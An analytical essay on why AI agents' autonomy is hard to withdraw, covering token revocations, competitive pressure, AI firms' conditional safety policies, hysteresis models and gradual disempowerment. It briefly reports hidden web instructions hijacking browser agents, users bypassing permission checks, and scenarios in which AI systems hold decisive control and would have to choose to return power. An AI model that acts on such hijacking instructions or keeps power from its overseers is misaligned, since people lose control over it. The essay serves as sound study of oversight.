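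On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all active tokens connecting Drift to Salesforce, including those of customers the attackers had not touched. Google later cancelled the tokens that linked Drift to its email service. On 28 August Salesforce cut off Salesloft's other products as a precaution, and about ten days later it restored all but Drift. Customers lost working connections and had to set them up again, and some had to replace passwords and keys that the attackers had found in the stolen records.

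This revocation met far less resistance than DigiCert's. A stolen token threatened the customers who relied on it, so they had little reason to ask for more time. Most could also manage for a while without a chat agent on their website, whereas Alegeus's clients could not easily manage without payments. Although a token can be cancelled instantly, the companies did not act until 12 days after the theft began, because they first had to discover it.

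### When an AI company cuts off other people's agents

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked OpenCode, an independent programming agent, and similar tools from running Claude on customers' monthly subscriptions. Subscribers had logged in through these tools and received tokens meant for Anthropic's own products, and the tools then identified themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. A subscription cost at most $200 a month, while Anthropic's official developer interface charged by volume, so heavy users saved a lot of money. Anthropic had never offered this arrangement and its terms prohibited it, but people had built on it because it worked.

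The block came without warning, and many users complained. An Anthropic engineer said the tools produced unusual traffic and made faults hard to diagnose. He or she also acknowledged that automatic filters had banned some accounts by mistake. Some subscribers cancelled, and OpenCode's developers quickly added support for OpenAI's subscriptions.

In April Anthropic also stopped letting subscriptions cover OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can carry out tasks using a user's accounts. Subscribers had about a day's notice and received a one-time credit. They could keep using Claude with OpenClaw if they paid based on usage. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had by then joined OpenAI, said he and a colleague had tried to dissuade Anthropic but only managed to delay the change by a week.

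These users could pay more or switch to another model. The withdrawal would have been much harder on a business that had set its prices assuming cheap access, or had designed its product around one model's behaviour. Anthropic alone controlled the tokens, so neither kind of user had a say in the decision.

### A right to delegate

Zhang and Xu propose limiting this kind of control. They are concerned with websites and apps that block a user's agent from doing a task the user could do by hand with an existing account. Their two model cases are the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, over automated shopping, and the dispute between the messaging app WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. They do not try to settle who was right in either case.

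The proposed "delegation right" would belong to the account holder, who could authorise an agent to use the account in the holder's name and end the arrangement at any time. The agent could do only what the holder was entitled to do and had authorised. Because the right would cover how someone uses an account, it would not entitle the agent's maker to copy the platform's data or demand a new interface.

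After an agent's maker has spent money adapting it to a particular platform and the user has spent time setting up tasks, the platform can demand a share of the gains if it has the power to block the agent. Economists call this hold-up, and people who expect it may never invest.

Zhang and Xu model the bargaining with the Shapley value, which gives each party the average value it adds across every order in which the parties could join. In an invented example, a user, an agent's maker and a platform together create $120 of value, and no smaller group can create any because the platform can block the agent, so each party's share is $40. If adapting the agent costs its maker $50, the maker won't do it, and all three parties lose a project worth more than it costs.

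Now suppose the law protects the agent's access, so that the user and the maker can create $90 together without the platform's cooperation. The same formula gives them $55 each and leaves the platform with $10. The maker now earns more than the $50 it spends, so it goes ahead.

Protecting agents' access unconditionally would create a different problem, because the maker does not bear all the harm its agent might do to other people. An agent that summarises a user's messages also reads what the user's friends wrote. With Facebook's apps, too, one person's consent exposed other people's data. Zhang and Xu therefore favour "certified delegation", in which agents that met published standards for security, record-keeping and limited data use would have protected access, and the platform could still refuse any others. They suggest that independent auditors under public oversight could certify agents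 instead of the platform when the platform competes with those agents.

In simulations, platform control reduced the agent maker's investment in all 14 versions of the model, and certification gave the best overall result in 13. The model uses illustrative numbers, not estimates from real markets, so the simulations cannot show how large the problem is.

In the proposal, "revocable" mainly means revocable by the user. A user who withdrew permission would cancel the agent's credentials and stop its unfinished tasks, and could have data deleted where the rules required it. The platform would have less freedom than it has now, because it could suspend a certified agent only for documented reasons. If the danger was disputed or fixable, the agent's maker would get notice, a chance to correct the problem and an appeal. In an emergency the platform could act first, but only for a limited time.

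Stolen tokens like Drift's would clearly justify an emergency suspension. DigiCert's missing underscore is a harder case, because experts disagreed about the danger as the deadline approached. Under a similar rule for agents, a platform that suspected a serious flaw might have to argue about the evidence while the agent kept its access. The safeguards that protect the maker's investment would then slow withdrawal, much as the court order delayed the revocation of Alegeus's certificates.

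Secure access also encourages people to build more on it. That is the purpose of the proposal, but each new integration makes access harder to withdraw. Zhang and Xu would require a certified agent's maker to honour the user's decision to revoke access, but would not require anyone to maintain a fallback.

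## Why does competition push autonomy up more easily than down?

A software vendor may hesitate to remove an autonomous feature, even one its customers could manage without, because they could move to a competitor that still offers it. The competitive ratchet is market pressure that makes firms match a rival's increase in autonomy and penalises a firm that reduces it alone. Companies that use agents also face this pressure, since a business that goes back to checking every invoice may become slower or more expensive than its rivals.

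### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell invoice agents that can pay bills under $5,000 without approval. The feature attracts customers, but each mistaken payment costs the vendor money in refunds and support. The table shows invented quarterly profits in millions of dollars, with A's listed first.

| | B keeps the feature | B withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the feature | 8, 8 | 12, 3 |
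| A withdraws it | 3, 12 | 9, 9 |

If B keeps the feature, A earns 8 by keeping it and 3 by withdrawing it. If B withdraws it, A earns 12 by keeping it and 9 by withdrawing it. A therefore does better by keeping the feature whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both keep it and earn 8. Each would earn 9 if they withdrew it together, because neither would lose customers to the other and both would stop paying for mistakes. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to withdraw together does not solve it, because each firm can gain 3 by breaking the promise.

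The game also shows why autonomy rises more easily than it falls. If neither firm has the feature, the first to add it raises its payoff from 9 to 12. If both have it, the first to withdraw it sees its payoff drop from 8 to 3. In practice the drop may be larger, because by then customers have arranged their staffing and software around the feature.

Real firms compete quarter after quarter and can respond to each other, which makes cooperation possible. Suppose both have withdrawn the feature and A brings it back. A earns 12 instead of 9 for one quarter, but then B brings it back too and both earn 8. A gains 3 once and then loses 1 every quarter, so its gain is gone after a year and it is worse off from then on. A firm that plans several years ahead therefore has a reason to leave the feature withdrawn.

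Going first is a harder way to reach such an agreement. If both firms have the feature and A withdraws it, A loses 5 in the first quarter. Even if B follows a quarter later, A gains only 1 per quarter after that, so it needs five quarters to recover the loss. And B may not follow, since doing so would cut its earnings from 12 to 9.

### When buyers pay for control

Suppose customers start to prefer agents that ask before paying, perhaps because their auditors insist on it. A firm without the feature then earns an extra amount, *b*, whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps the feature, a firm that withdraws it earns 3 + *b* instead of 8, which is better when *b* is more than 5. If the rival has withdrawn it, a firm that does the same earns 9 + *b* instead of 12, which is better when *b* is more than 3.

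| Extra profit from control (*b*) | If the rival keeps the feature | If the rival withdraws it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep (8 against 3) | Keep (12 against 9) | Both keep it |
| 4 | Keep (8 against 7) | Withdraw (13 against 12) | Both keep it or both withdraw it, depending on what each expects |
| 6 | Withdraw (9 against 8) | Withdraw (15 against 12) | Both withdraw it |

When *b* is 4, neither firm will withdraw first, but neither would break an agreement to withdraw together. Each only needs to be confident that the other will withdraw too, and a public standard with a common starting date might provide that confidence. The ratchet disappears when *b* is more than 5, because a firm then gains by withdrawing alone.

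Making the feature more expensive to keep would have the same effect. If vendors had to compensate customers for every mistaken payment, and this cost each of them more than 5 a quarter, both would withdraw the feature even if customers still wanted it.

### How quickly rivals matched two features

AI companies' launch announcements give dates for two increases in autonomy. The first is an agent that operates a computer or web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The second is a coding agent that can work without a person approving each action.

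| Increment | Date | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Computer or browser use | 22 October 2024 | Anthropic: computer use, a test version for developers |
| | 11 December 2024 | Google: Project Mariner, a browser agent for selected testers |
| | 23 January 2025 | OpenAI: Operator, a browser agent for some paying US users |
| | August 2025 | Anthropic: Claude for Chrome, a trial with 1,000 subscribers |
| | 21 October 2025 | OpenAI: Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent |
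| Coding without approval of each action | 24 February 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Code, which asks for approval by default |
| | 16 April 2025 | OpenAI: Codex CLI, with an optional "full auto" mode |
| | 18 April 2025 | Anthropic: a guide describing a Claude Code setting that skips all permission checks |
| | 16 May 2025 | OpenAI: Codex, which completes tasks on remote computers |
| | 19 May 2025 | GitHub: a Copilot agent that works in the background |
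| | 20 May 2025 | Google: Jules, a similar agent, opened to the public |
| | March 2026 | Anthropic: a preview of auto mode, with automated checks in place of most approvals |
| | August 2026 | Anthropic: auto mode becomes the default |

After Anthropic released computer use, Google followed in seven weeks and OpenAI in three months. If the invoice firms moved at that speed, the first to add a feature would keep its 12 for about three months before its rival caught up.

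A quick match doesn't prove that one company copied another. Google can hardly have built Project Mariner from nothing in seven weeks, and press reports had described a similar project at OpenAI in February 2024, eight months before Anthropic's release. The three coding agents that appeared within five days in May 2025 must have been in development at the same time. Google had shown Jules to testers in December 2024, and GitHub had previewed its agent in February 2025. Several companies probably saw the same opportunity once their models were good enough. Competition may still have affected how early they released these products and how much they let them do.

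Anthropic's browser trial suggests some pressure of this kind. Web pages can contain hidden instructions that hijack an agent, and in Anthropic's tests these attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before it added new defences and 11.2% afterwards. The company, which called browser agents inevitable, limited the trial to 1,000 people because of this risk but went ahead before solving the problem.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 look more like a response to a rival. For the TIME report *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, Heath (2026) interviewed more than 20 people, including OpenAI executives, customers and competitors. 爱范儿's Chinese summary of the report, *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), describes how Claude Code gave Anthropic an early lead among programmers and businesses. OpenAI conceded that it had neglected both markets while ChatGPT was growing. It scaled back Atlas and its video generator Sora, moved staff and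 computing power to Codex, and built Codex's agent abilities into ChatGPT Work. A lot of money was at stake, since Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion while OpenAI's was about $40 billion. OpenAI's retreat from Atlas was a change of priorities rather than a step back from autonomy, because it was expanding its other agents at the same time.

If a company withdraws the feature, its customers can switch to rivals that still offer it, whether those rivals copied it or developed it independently.

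### Rivals in the companies' safety policies

The game predicts that firms will avoid promising restraint unless their rivals show it too. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written safety policies that depend partly on what competitors do. These policies cover catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons, and decisions to train or release a model. They do not cover everyday permissions such as paying invoices, but a company that withholds those permissions while its rivals grant them runs a similar commercial risk.

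In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. It added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

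Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. If several developers adopt similar clauses, a single careless release gives all of them a reason to relax their safeguards. Each could stay slightly safer than the worst company while the whole industry's standards fell. But a conditional promise can also discourage carelessness. In the repeated game, a firm has a reason to keep the agreement only because it expects its rival to respond to a breach. Similarly, a careless developer can expect a smaller advantage if it knows others will relax their safeguards too.

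The framework was still in use on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, and puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. A competitor without such monitoring could use that computing power to serve customers or train models, so the overhead is one measure of what a company may give up by being careful when its competitors are not.

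Anthropic has changed its policy more. Under the safety levels in its original 2023 policy, quoted by PC Gamer, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy matched each level of capability with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

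Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

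Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also makes some promises that depend on competitors. The main ones concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
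| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
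| A competitor has a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In terms of the invoice game, Anthropic promises to withdraw if its rival does, even though it could earn 12 by keeping the feature. It doesn't promise to withdraw if the rival keeps the feature, in which case withdrawing would leave it with 3. This could help careful companies cooperate. But the second promise requires strong evidence about every competitor, so a single careless or secretive competitor could release Anthropic from it.

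Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely see the change as a broken promise. Some have concluded that voluntary safety commitments are worthless, and many now expect Anthropic to make an effort only where it would not seriously interfere with business. Critics also point out that Anthropic could have made the original promise conditional on other companies' behaviour and did not. This objection is strong because competition between AI companies was already well known in 2023. If a company drops a promise when competition makes it hard to keep, rivals have little reason to rely on its next one.

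Anthropic's defence is that it can still choose to pause, and in April 2026 it added wording to make clear that it may do so whenever it thinks fit. In November it announced a six-week delay to its next model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), and its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). So investors do not always punish restraint, though briefly delaying a new product hurts a company far less than removing one that customers already use.

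### Agreeing to stop together

If no company wants to hold back alone, they could all agree to hold back together. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Earlier that month Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested "common limits" on training, under which developers would commit not to go past a certain point until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

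Such an agreement needs a measure that works for every company. Pachocki suggested basing the limits on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and a lower figure means better prediction. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token.

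For example, suppose two models each have a total prediction error of 260 units on the same 100-word passage. One divides the passage into 130 tokens, so its average error is 2.0 per token. The other divides it into 200 tokens and averages 1.3. Under a limit based on the average per token, the second model would seem much more advanced, although both predict the passage equally well. Measuring error per word or per character would correct for this. But each company would still have to trust the others' figures, and in the game a firm gains most by secretly keeping the feature while its rival withdraws it.

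A slowdown also requires every leading developer to take part. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* judged that slowing AI development was hard, and that getting all of those developers to agree on how to do it was even harder.

### Customers who want control

Business customers have a reason to favor vendors that let them control AI agents, because they suffer when an agent deletes a database or pays the wrong supplier. When GitHub launched its coding agent in May 2025, an administrator at a large business had to turn it on before employees could use it, and a person had to approve the agent's proposed changes before they could trigger automated testing and release. GitHub presumably expected these limits to help it sell the agent to such customers.

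Vendors can satisfy customers who want control without withdrawing autonomy from anyone else. In the two-firm game, each firm makes one choice for the whole market, but a real vendor can offer a setting that lets cautious businesses keep the approvals and others turn them off. Demand for control may therefore produce more settings without lowering the highest level of autonomy on sale.

The software's buyer and its users may also want different things. A security manager may insist on approval prompts that programmers find tedious, and most Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again. Unless the manager can lock the setting, the vendor may earn extra profit from selling control while its customers' employees work much as they would without it.

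Job applicants can also reward careful companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In the game, this would be another source of *b*.

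Amodei has an interest in this account, gives no figures for how often rivals changed their behaviour, and accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting method but suspects that some applicants praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. He objects more to Anthropic racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in order to run its Race to the Top, because this leads other companies to race for superintelligence too. He considers this a bad trade-off because Anthropic's safety standards are, in his view, far from adequate and because, as Amodei concedes, a company can still pull others upward from second place. On this view, the same company can increase the competitive pressure to raise capability while reducing the pressure to lower safety standards.

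### Driving systems that too few people wanted

Carmakers have recently withdrawn autonomy without needing an agreement. Driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the driver must keep watching the road, even if the system allows them to take their hands off the wheel. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks.

Mercedes-Benz was the first company to offer a Level 3 system in the United States, launching Drive Pilot in late 2023. By January 2026 it had "temporarily scrapped" the system, as Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's update of the 7 Series, according to S&P Global (2026), and Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there was not yet enough demand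 to make Level 3 profitable.

Its limits and price help explain why few drivers wanted it. EVMagz reports that in the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on selected highways in California and parts of Nevada, in good weather and behind another vehicle. The driver had to be ready to take over within ten seconds. According to S&P Global, eyes-off driving cost €6,000 to €7,000 in Germany, where it had limited use and regularly deactivated.

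These withdrawals fit the game if its payoffs are changed. A firm that keeps a feature its rival has dropped earns 12 only if the feature attracts the rival's customers. If hardly anyone will pay for the feature, a firm that drops it loses little and saves the cost of maintaining it. There was also little workflow lock-in, because few people can have organised their routines around a system that worked on so few roads.

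Rising costs and changes among suppliers contributed along with weak demand, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. None of these reports describes a carmaker that gave up a popular system because it was dangerous, which would be a much harder test of the ratchet. The carmakers may also have reached similar decisions without copying each other, since they faced the same high costs and unenthusiastic buyers.

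Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with a newer system it calls Level 2++, which combines navigation with more advanced assistance but requires the driver to supervise. As Feng and colleagues use the terms, the new system may have more agency but less autonomy than the old one. Customers can accept this step down because they get help in more places in exchange for watching the road.

The step-down may not last. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles per hour and testing a driverless taxi in Abu Dhabi. If drivers buy the faster system, BMW will have a reason to bring back its own Level 3 system, and the first company to withdraw after that will have more to lose than it did in 2026.

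## How do these pressures add up, and when does withdrawal stop being worthwhile?

Hysteresis is the gap between the level of expected harm at which a company would refuse to grant autonomy and the higher level at which it would withdraw it. Lost skills, broken integrations and departing customers widen this gap by making withdrawal more expensive. A company can therefore have sound financial reasons to keep an agent that it would refuse to install today.

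In influential work on hysteresis in business decisions, the economist Avinash Dixit studied a firm that pays to enter a market and pays again to leave it, while the price of its product moves at random (*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, 1989). The firm waits for a high price before entering, then stays until the price has dropped far below that level. Consistent with this, Dixit noted in *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992) that firms often stay in business for long periods while losing money. Rising harm from an AI agent has the same effect as a falling price.

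### Two thresholds for the invoice agent

A simple version of the model needs five quantities:

- *B* is the agent's monthly benefit.
- *h* is the expected monthly harm, beyond what human clerks would cause by their own mistakes. A one in a hundred chance each month of a $500,000 fraud counts as $5,000.
- *S* is the set-up cost.
- *W* is the withdrawal cost.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less the company values money it will receive later. At 1% a month, $1 every month forever is worth 1/*r*, or $100, today.

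Before the company grants the autonomy, the agent's future is worth (*B* − *h*)/*r*. The company should go ahead if this is more than *S*, that is, if *h* is below *B* − *rS*.

Once the agent is running, the company cannot recover the *S* it spent, so *S* no longer affects the decision. Withdrawal would save *h* − *B* a month, worth (*h* − *B*)/*r* today, and would cost *W*. The company should withdraw only if *h* is above *B* + *rW*.

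The invoice agent saves $10,000 a month. Suppose it cost $60,000 to set up and, after two years, would cost $600,000 to withdraw. At a discount rate of 1% a month, the company would not grant the autonomy if it expected more than $9,400 of harm a month, but after two years it would withdraw the autonomy only if it expected more than $16,000.

| Expected monthly harm | Company without the agent | Company that has used it for two years |
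|---|---|---|
| Below $9,400 | Grants the autonomy | Keeps it |
| $9,400 to $16,000 | Refuses | Keeps it |
| Above $16,000 | Refuses | Withdraws it |

If the harm is $13,000 a month, for example, the company loses $3,000 a month by keeping the agent. Ending that loss is worth $300,000 today, but withdrawal would cost twice that.

At a discount rate of 2% a month, the company would not withdraw until the harm passed $22,000. A manager who expects to change jobs next year may behave as if the rate were even higher, because the cost of withdrawal would come out of this year's budget and most of the savings would go to a successor.

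### How the withdrawal cost grows

The $600,000 builds up over time. The table gives an invented breakdown.

| | At launch | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and training people to check invoices | $5,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| Rebuilding software and suppliers' connections | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Late fees and lost discounts during the change | $10,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
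| Customers who leave because of the disruption | $0 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Withdrawal cost (*W*) | $20,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Monthly harm above which the company withdraws | $10,200 | $12,000 | $16,000 |

The figure in the first row grows as clerks leave or lose practice, and the figure in the second grows as more software comes to rely on the agent. The company can also lose customers to competitors. If those customers brought in $1,500 of profit a month and never return, the loss is worth $150,000 today.

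The company's decision therefore depends on when it learns of the harm. If it learns after one year that the agent causes $13,000 of harm a month, it withdraws the agent, but if it learns this after two years, it keeps the agent, even though the agent is no safer.

The rule for granting autonomy leaves out *W* because it assumes that the harm will never change. A company that may have to withdraw autonomy later should count part of *W* at the start. A one-in-five chance of paying $600,000 in two years has an expected cost of about $95,000 today, more than the set-up cost. An expiry date alone would not reduce *W*.

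### Why uncertainty widens the gap

So far the company has treated its estimate of the harm as final. The firm in Dixit's model has a reason to put off leaving because it knows that prices may recover. Dixit treats the decision to leave as an option, which is a right to act later at a known cost. The company can likewise pay to remove its agent next month instead of today, and by then it may know more.

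Suppose the invoice company expects the agent to cause $17,000 of harm a month, just above the threshold for withdrawing it. An audit due in a month will show whether the true figure is $24,000 or $10,000, which are equally likely. Withdrawing the agent today is worth $100,000 more than keeping it forever, since the company would spend $600,000 to save an average of $7,000 a month. Waiting for the audit is worth about $396,000 more than keeping it forever. If the figure turns out to be $24,000, the company can still withdraw the agent, which is then worth $800,000. If it is $10,000, the company keeps the agent and avoids spending $600,000 for nothing.

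The same reasoning makes a company without an agent slower to adopt one, so uncertainty widens the gap at both ends. Dixit found that the gap was significant even when the costs of entering and leaving were small. A company that has kept its withdrawal cost low may still wait a long time before withdrawing its agent.

Waiting makes sense only if the evidence will arrive. If the vendor promises another fix every month, the company can keep finding reasons to wait while the cost of withdrawal rises. The calculation also measures harm in money, which works better for a mistaken payment than for an injury.

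### Harm to other people

The company counts only the harm it has to pay for. Suppose the agent causes $20,000 of harm a month, of which $8,000 falls on the company and $12,000 falls on suppliers through late payments and leaked bank details. Counting only its $8,000, the company grants the autonomy and has no reason to withdraw it. If it had to compensate its suppliers in full, it would withdraw the autonomy, because $20,000 is above the $16,000 threshold.

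Suppliers would also bear some of the cost of withdrawal. If they had to spend $300,000 changing their software, the threshold for everyone together would be $19,000, and whether to withdraw would be a much closer call. So a company that ignores outsiders may keep an agent too long, or remove one without considering the people who have come to rely on it.

### Is the agent useful, or just hard to remove?

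Companies may keep agents simply because agents are useful. The reluctance of the programmers who held back tasks from METR's experiment mostly reflects *B*, since doing a few tasks by hand would not have required anyone to rehire staff or rebuild software.

In the invoice example, *B* accounts for $10,000 of the $16,000 threshold and *W* for the remaining $6,000. If the harm is $7,000 a month, the company would keep the agent even if withdrawing it cost nothing. If the harm is $13,000, the company keeps the agent only because withdrawal is expensive.

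An observer who sees only that the company has kept its agent cannot tell these cases apart. Looking at similar companies that are choosing for the first time would help. If they install the agent knowing everything its current users know about the harm, it is probably worth having. If they refuse it while current users keep it, lock-in is the likelier explanation. The comparison is imperfect because early adopters may have had the most to gain from the agent.

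A long interruption would provide a better test. Suppose a ban lasts until the company has hired clerks and reopened its old channels, and so has already paid the withdrawal cost. If the company brings the agent back as soon as the ban ends, it values the agent. If it stays with the clerks, the withdrawal cost had kept the agent in place.

Dependence can also make an agent look more useful than it is. The invoice agent saves $10,000 a month compared with clerks who check invoices regularly. Compared with the company's current staff, who have not checked an invoice for two years, it might seem to save $14,000. The extra $4,000 would disappear once the staff had retrained, so it belongs in *W* rather than *B*.

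### Why a company might not go back even if switching were free

If withdrawal cost nothing, the invoice company's thresholds would be $9,400 and $10,000, and hysteresis would almost disappear. But *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows that a company in this position might still never return to human labour.

In one model, a company gives each task to whichever person or AI agent has the lowest risk-adjusted cost. This is the direct cost plus λ*R*, where *R* measures risk and λ is how much the company cares about it. An AI agent's risk covers unreliability, breaches of regulation and damage to the company's reputation. Suppose that on this measure clerks cost $20,000 a month and an agent costs $25,000. The company switches to the agent when the agent's cost falls to $18,000, and has no reason to switch back when it falls further to $15,000.

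Banerjee and colleagues call this the "irreversibility of automation". It depends on four assumptions:

- The human costs stay the same.
- The AI's costs, including its risks, never rise.
- Switching costs are negligible.
- No outside rule restricts the choice.

Under these assumptions the result is almost obvious, because an agent that is already cheaper and never becomes more expensive will stay cheaper. The paper presents it as a conditional result, not a forecast, and lists several changes that could reverse it, including better-trained workers, new regulation and an increase in the AI's risk.

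Companies usually want to withdraw an agent because its risk has increased. Suppose a newly discovered flaw adds $6,000 a month to the risk, which brings the agent's cost to $21,000 a month. A company that can switch for free then goes back to its clerks, but one that has to pay $600,000 to switch would not go back until the agent cost more than $26,000 a month.

The assumption that switching is free may also stop being true after the company automates. A company that looks only at current costs gives people no work while the agent is cheaper, so nobody stays in practice. When the flaw appears, the company has to pay to rebuild its human capacity. A legal minimum for human work would help only up to a point, because in the model a company gives people exactly the required share when they are more expensive.

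### When a whole society depends on AI

The invoice company can always decide to withdraw the AI's autonomy, however high the cost. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that society as a whole could lose the ability to make such a decision, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

The argument starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do this work better or more cheaply, people lose much of their leverage. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how this would happen in three areas. In the economy, AI would replace workers and take over business decisions. In culture, AI would produce a flood of content and might exploit people's psychological weaknesses. In politics, AI would run the state effectively,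 but people would no longer have a working means of democratic participation.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the change to be hard to reverse because losses in one area make it harder to correct losses in the others. Voters might want to tax AI companies, for example, but a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has less reason to listen to voters. Competition would discourage any country from holding back alone. In terms of the model, *W* would rise while the people who wanted to withdraw autonomy lost the income and influence to do so.

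*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, tries to make this kind of loss measurable. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to examine "decisive coalitions", groups that can settle a question if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would take away this power. The report proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

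In a hypothetical committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

If AIs replace people one at a time in a five-member group that decides by majority vote, the second replacement leaves three people who can win without AI support only if they all agree. After the third, the AI members can decide everything by themselves, even though people still hold two seats.

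Moon and Boudreaux call this route "AI enfranchisement". People can also lose influence through "disenfranchisement", when an organisation removes them from a decision, or through "agenda control", when AI chooses the options they see. For example, if an AI system cut twenty proposals to three before a committee met, five people could still cast every vote, so counting seats would not reveal their loss of influence.

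The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, gives three reasons why people might not recover from it. People might no longer have the skills to take back control, removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex, and the AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back. The invoice company faces the first two problems on a smaller scale, but not the third, because its agent has no vote on its own removal.

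Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles, in order to spot the trend early. The model defines an end state but does not show that any society is close to one. In June 2026 Boudreaux and colleagues were still developing the "agency audits" that would apply these ideas to new AI models.

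Sienicki and Sienicki consider the danger existential only if people permanently lose the means of revising what AI does. They distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that people will keep or regain it. Heavy dependence on AI would not by itself make a loss of influence permanent. A society might let AI make most of its decisions and still have courts, elections and trained people that could change the arrangement, while another that leaves more decisions to people might have no working way to take back the rest.

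### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Some critics doubt that everyone would lose power. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI (AI that does not pursue what people want) or end with a few people holding most of the power. People would still own capital after their wages disappeared, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The leaders of the main governments and AI companies would be few enough to coordinate, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The notes estimate that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

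Defenders of the paper reply that formal power does not always bring real power. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how they do it or where the money goes. Ownership of capital also depends on the state continuing to enforce property rights. Even if the critics are right that a few people would stay in charge, everyone else would have lost the ability to withdraw AI's autonomy. This outcome could also fit the end state in RAND's model, a single decisive coalition, since that coalition might consist of people.

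Handing decisions to AI may not be bad at all. People are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might serve their interests better than they do themselves. Society might then keep relying on AI because it is useful, just as companies keep agents. That is a good reason to grant autonomy, but people still need to be able to withdraw it, because they may discover only later that the AI was less well aligned than they thought.

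Hysteresis weakens another objection, that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond with AI's help. Time helps only if people learn about the harm faster than the cost of withdrawal rises. The invoice company understood its problem well when it learned, after two years, of $13,000 in monthly harm, but it still had no financial reason to act.

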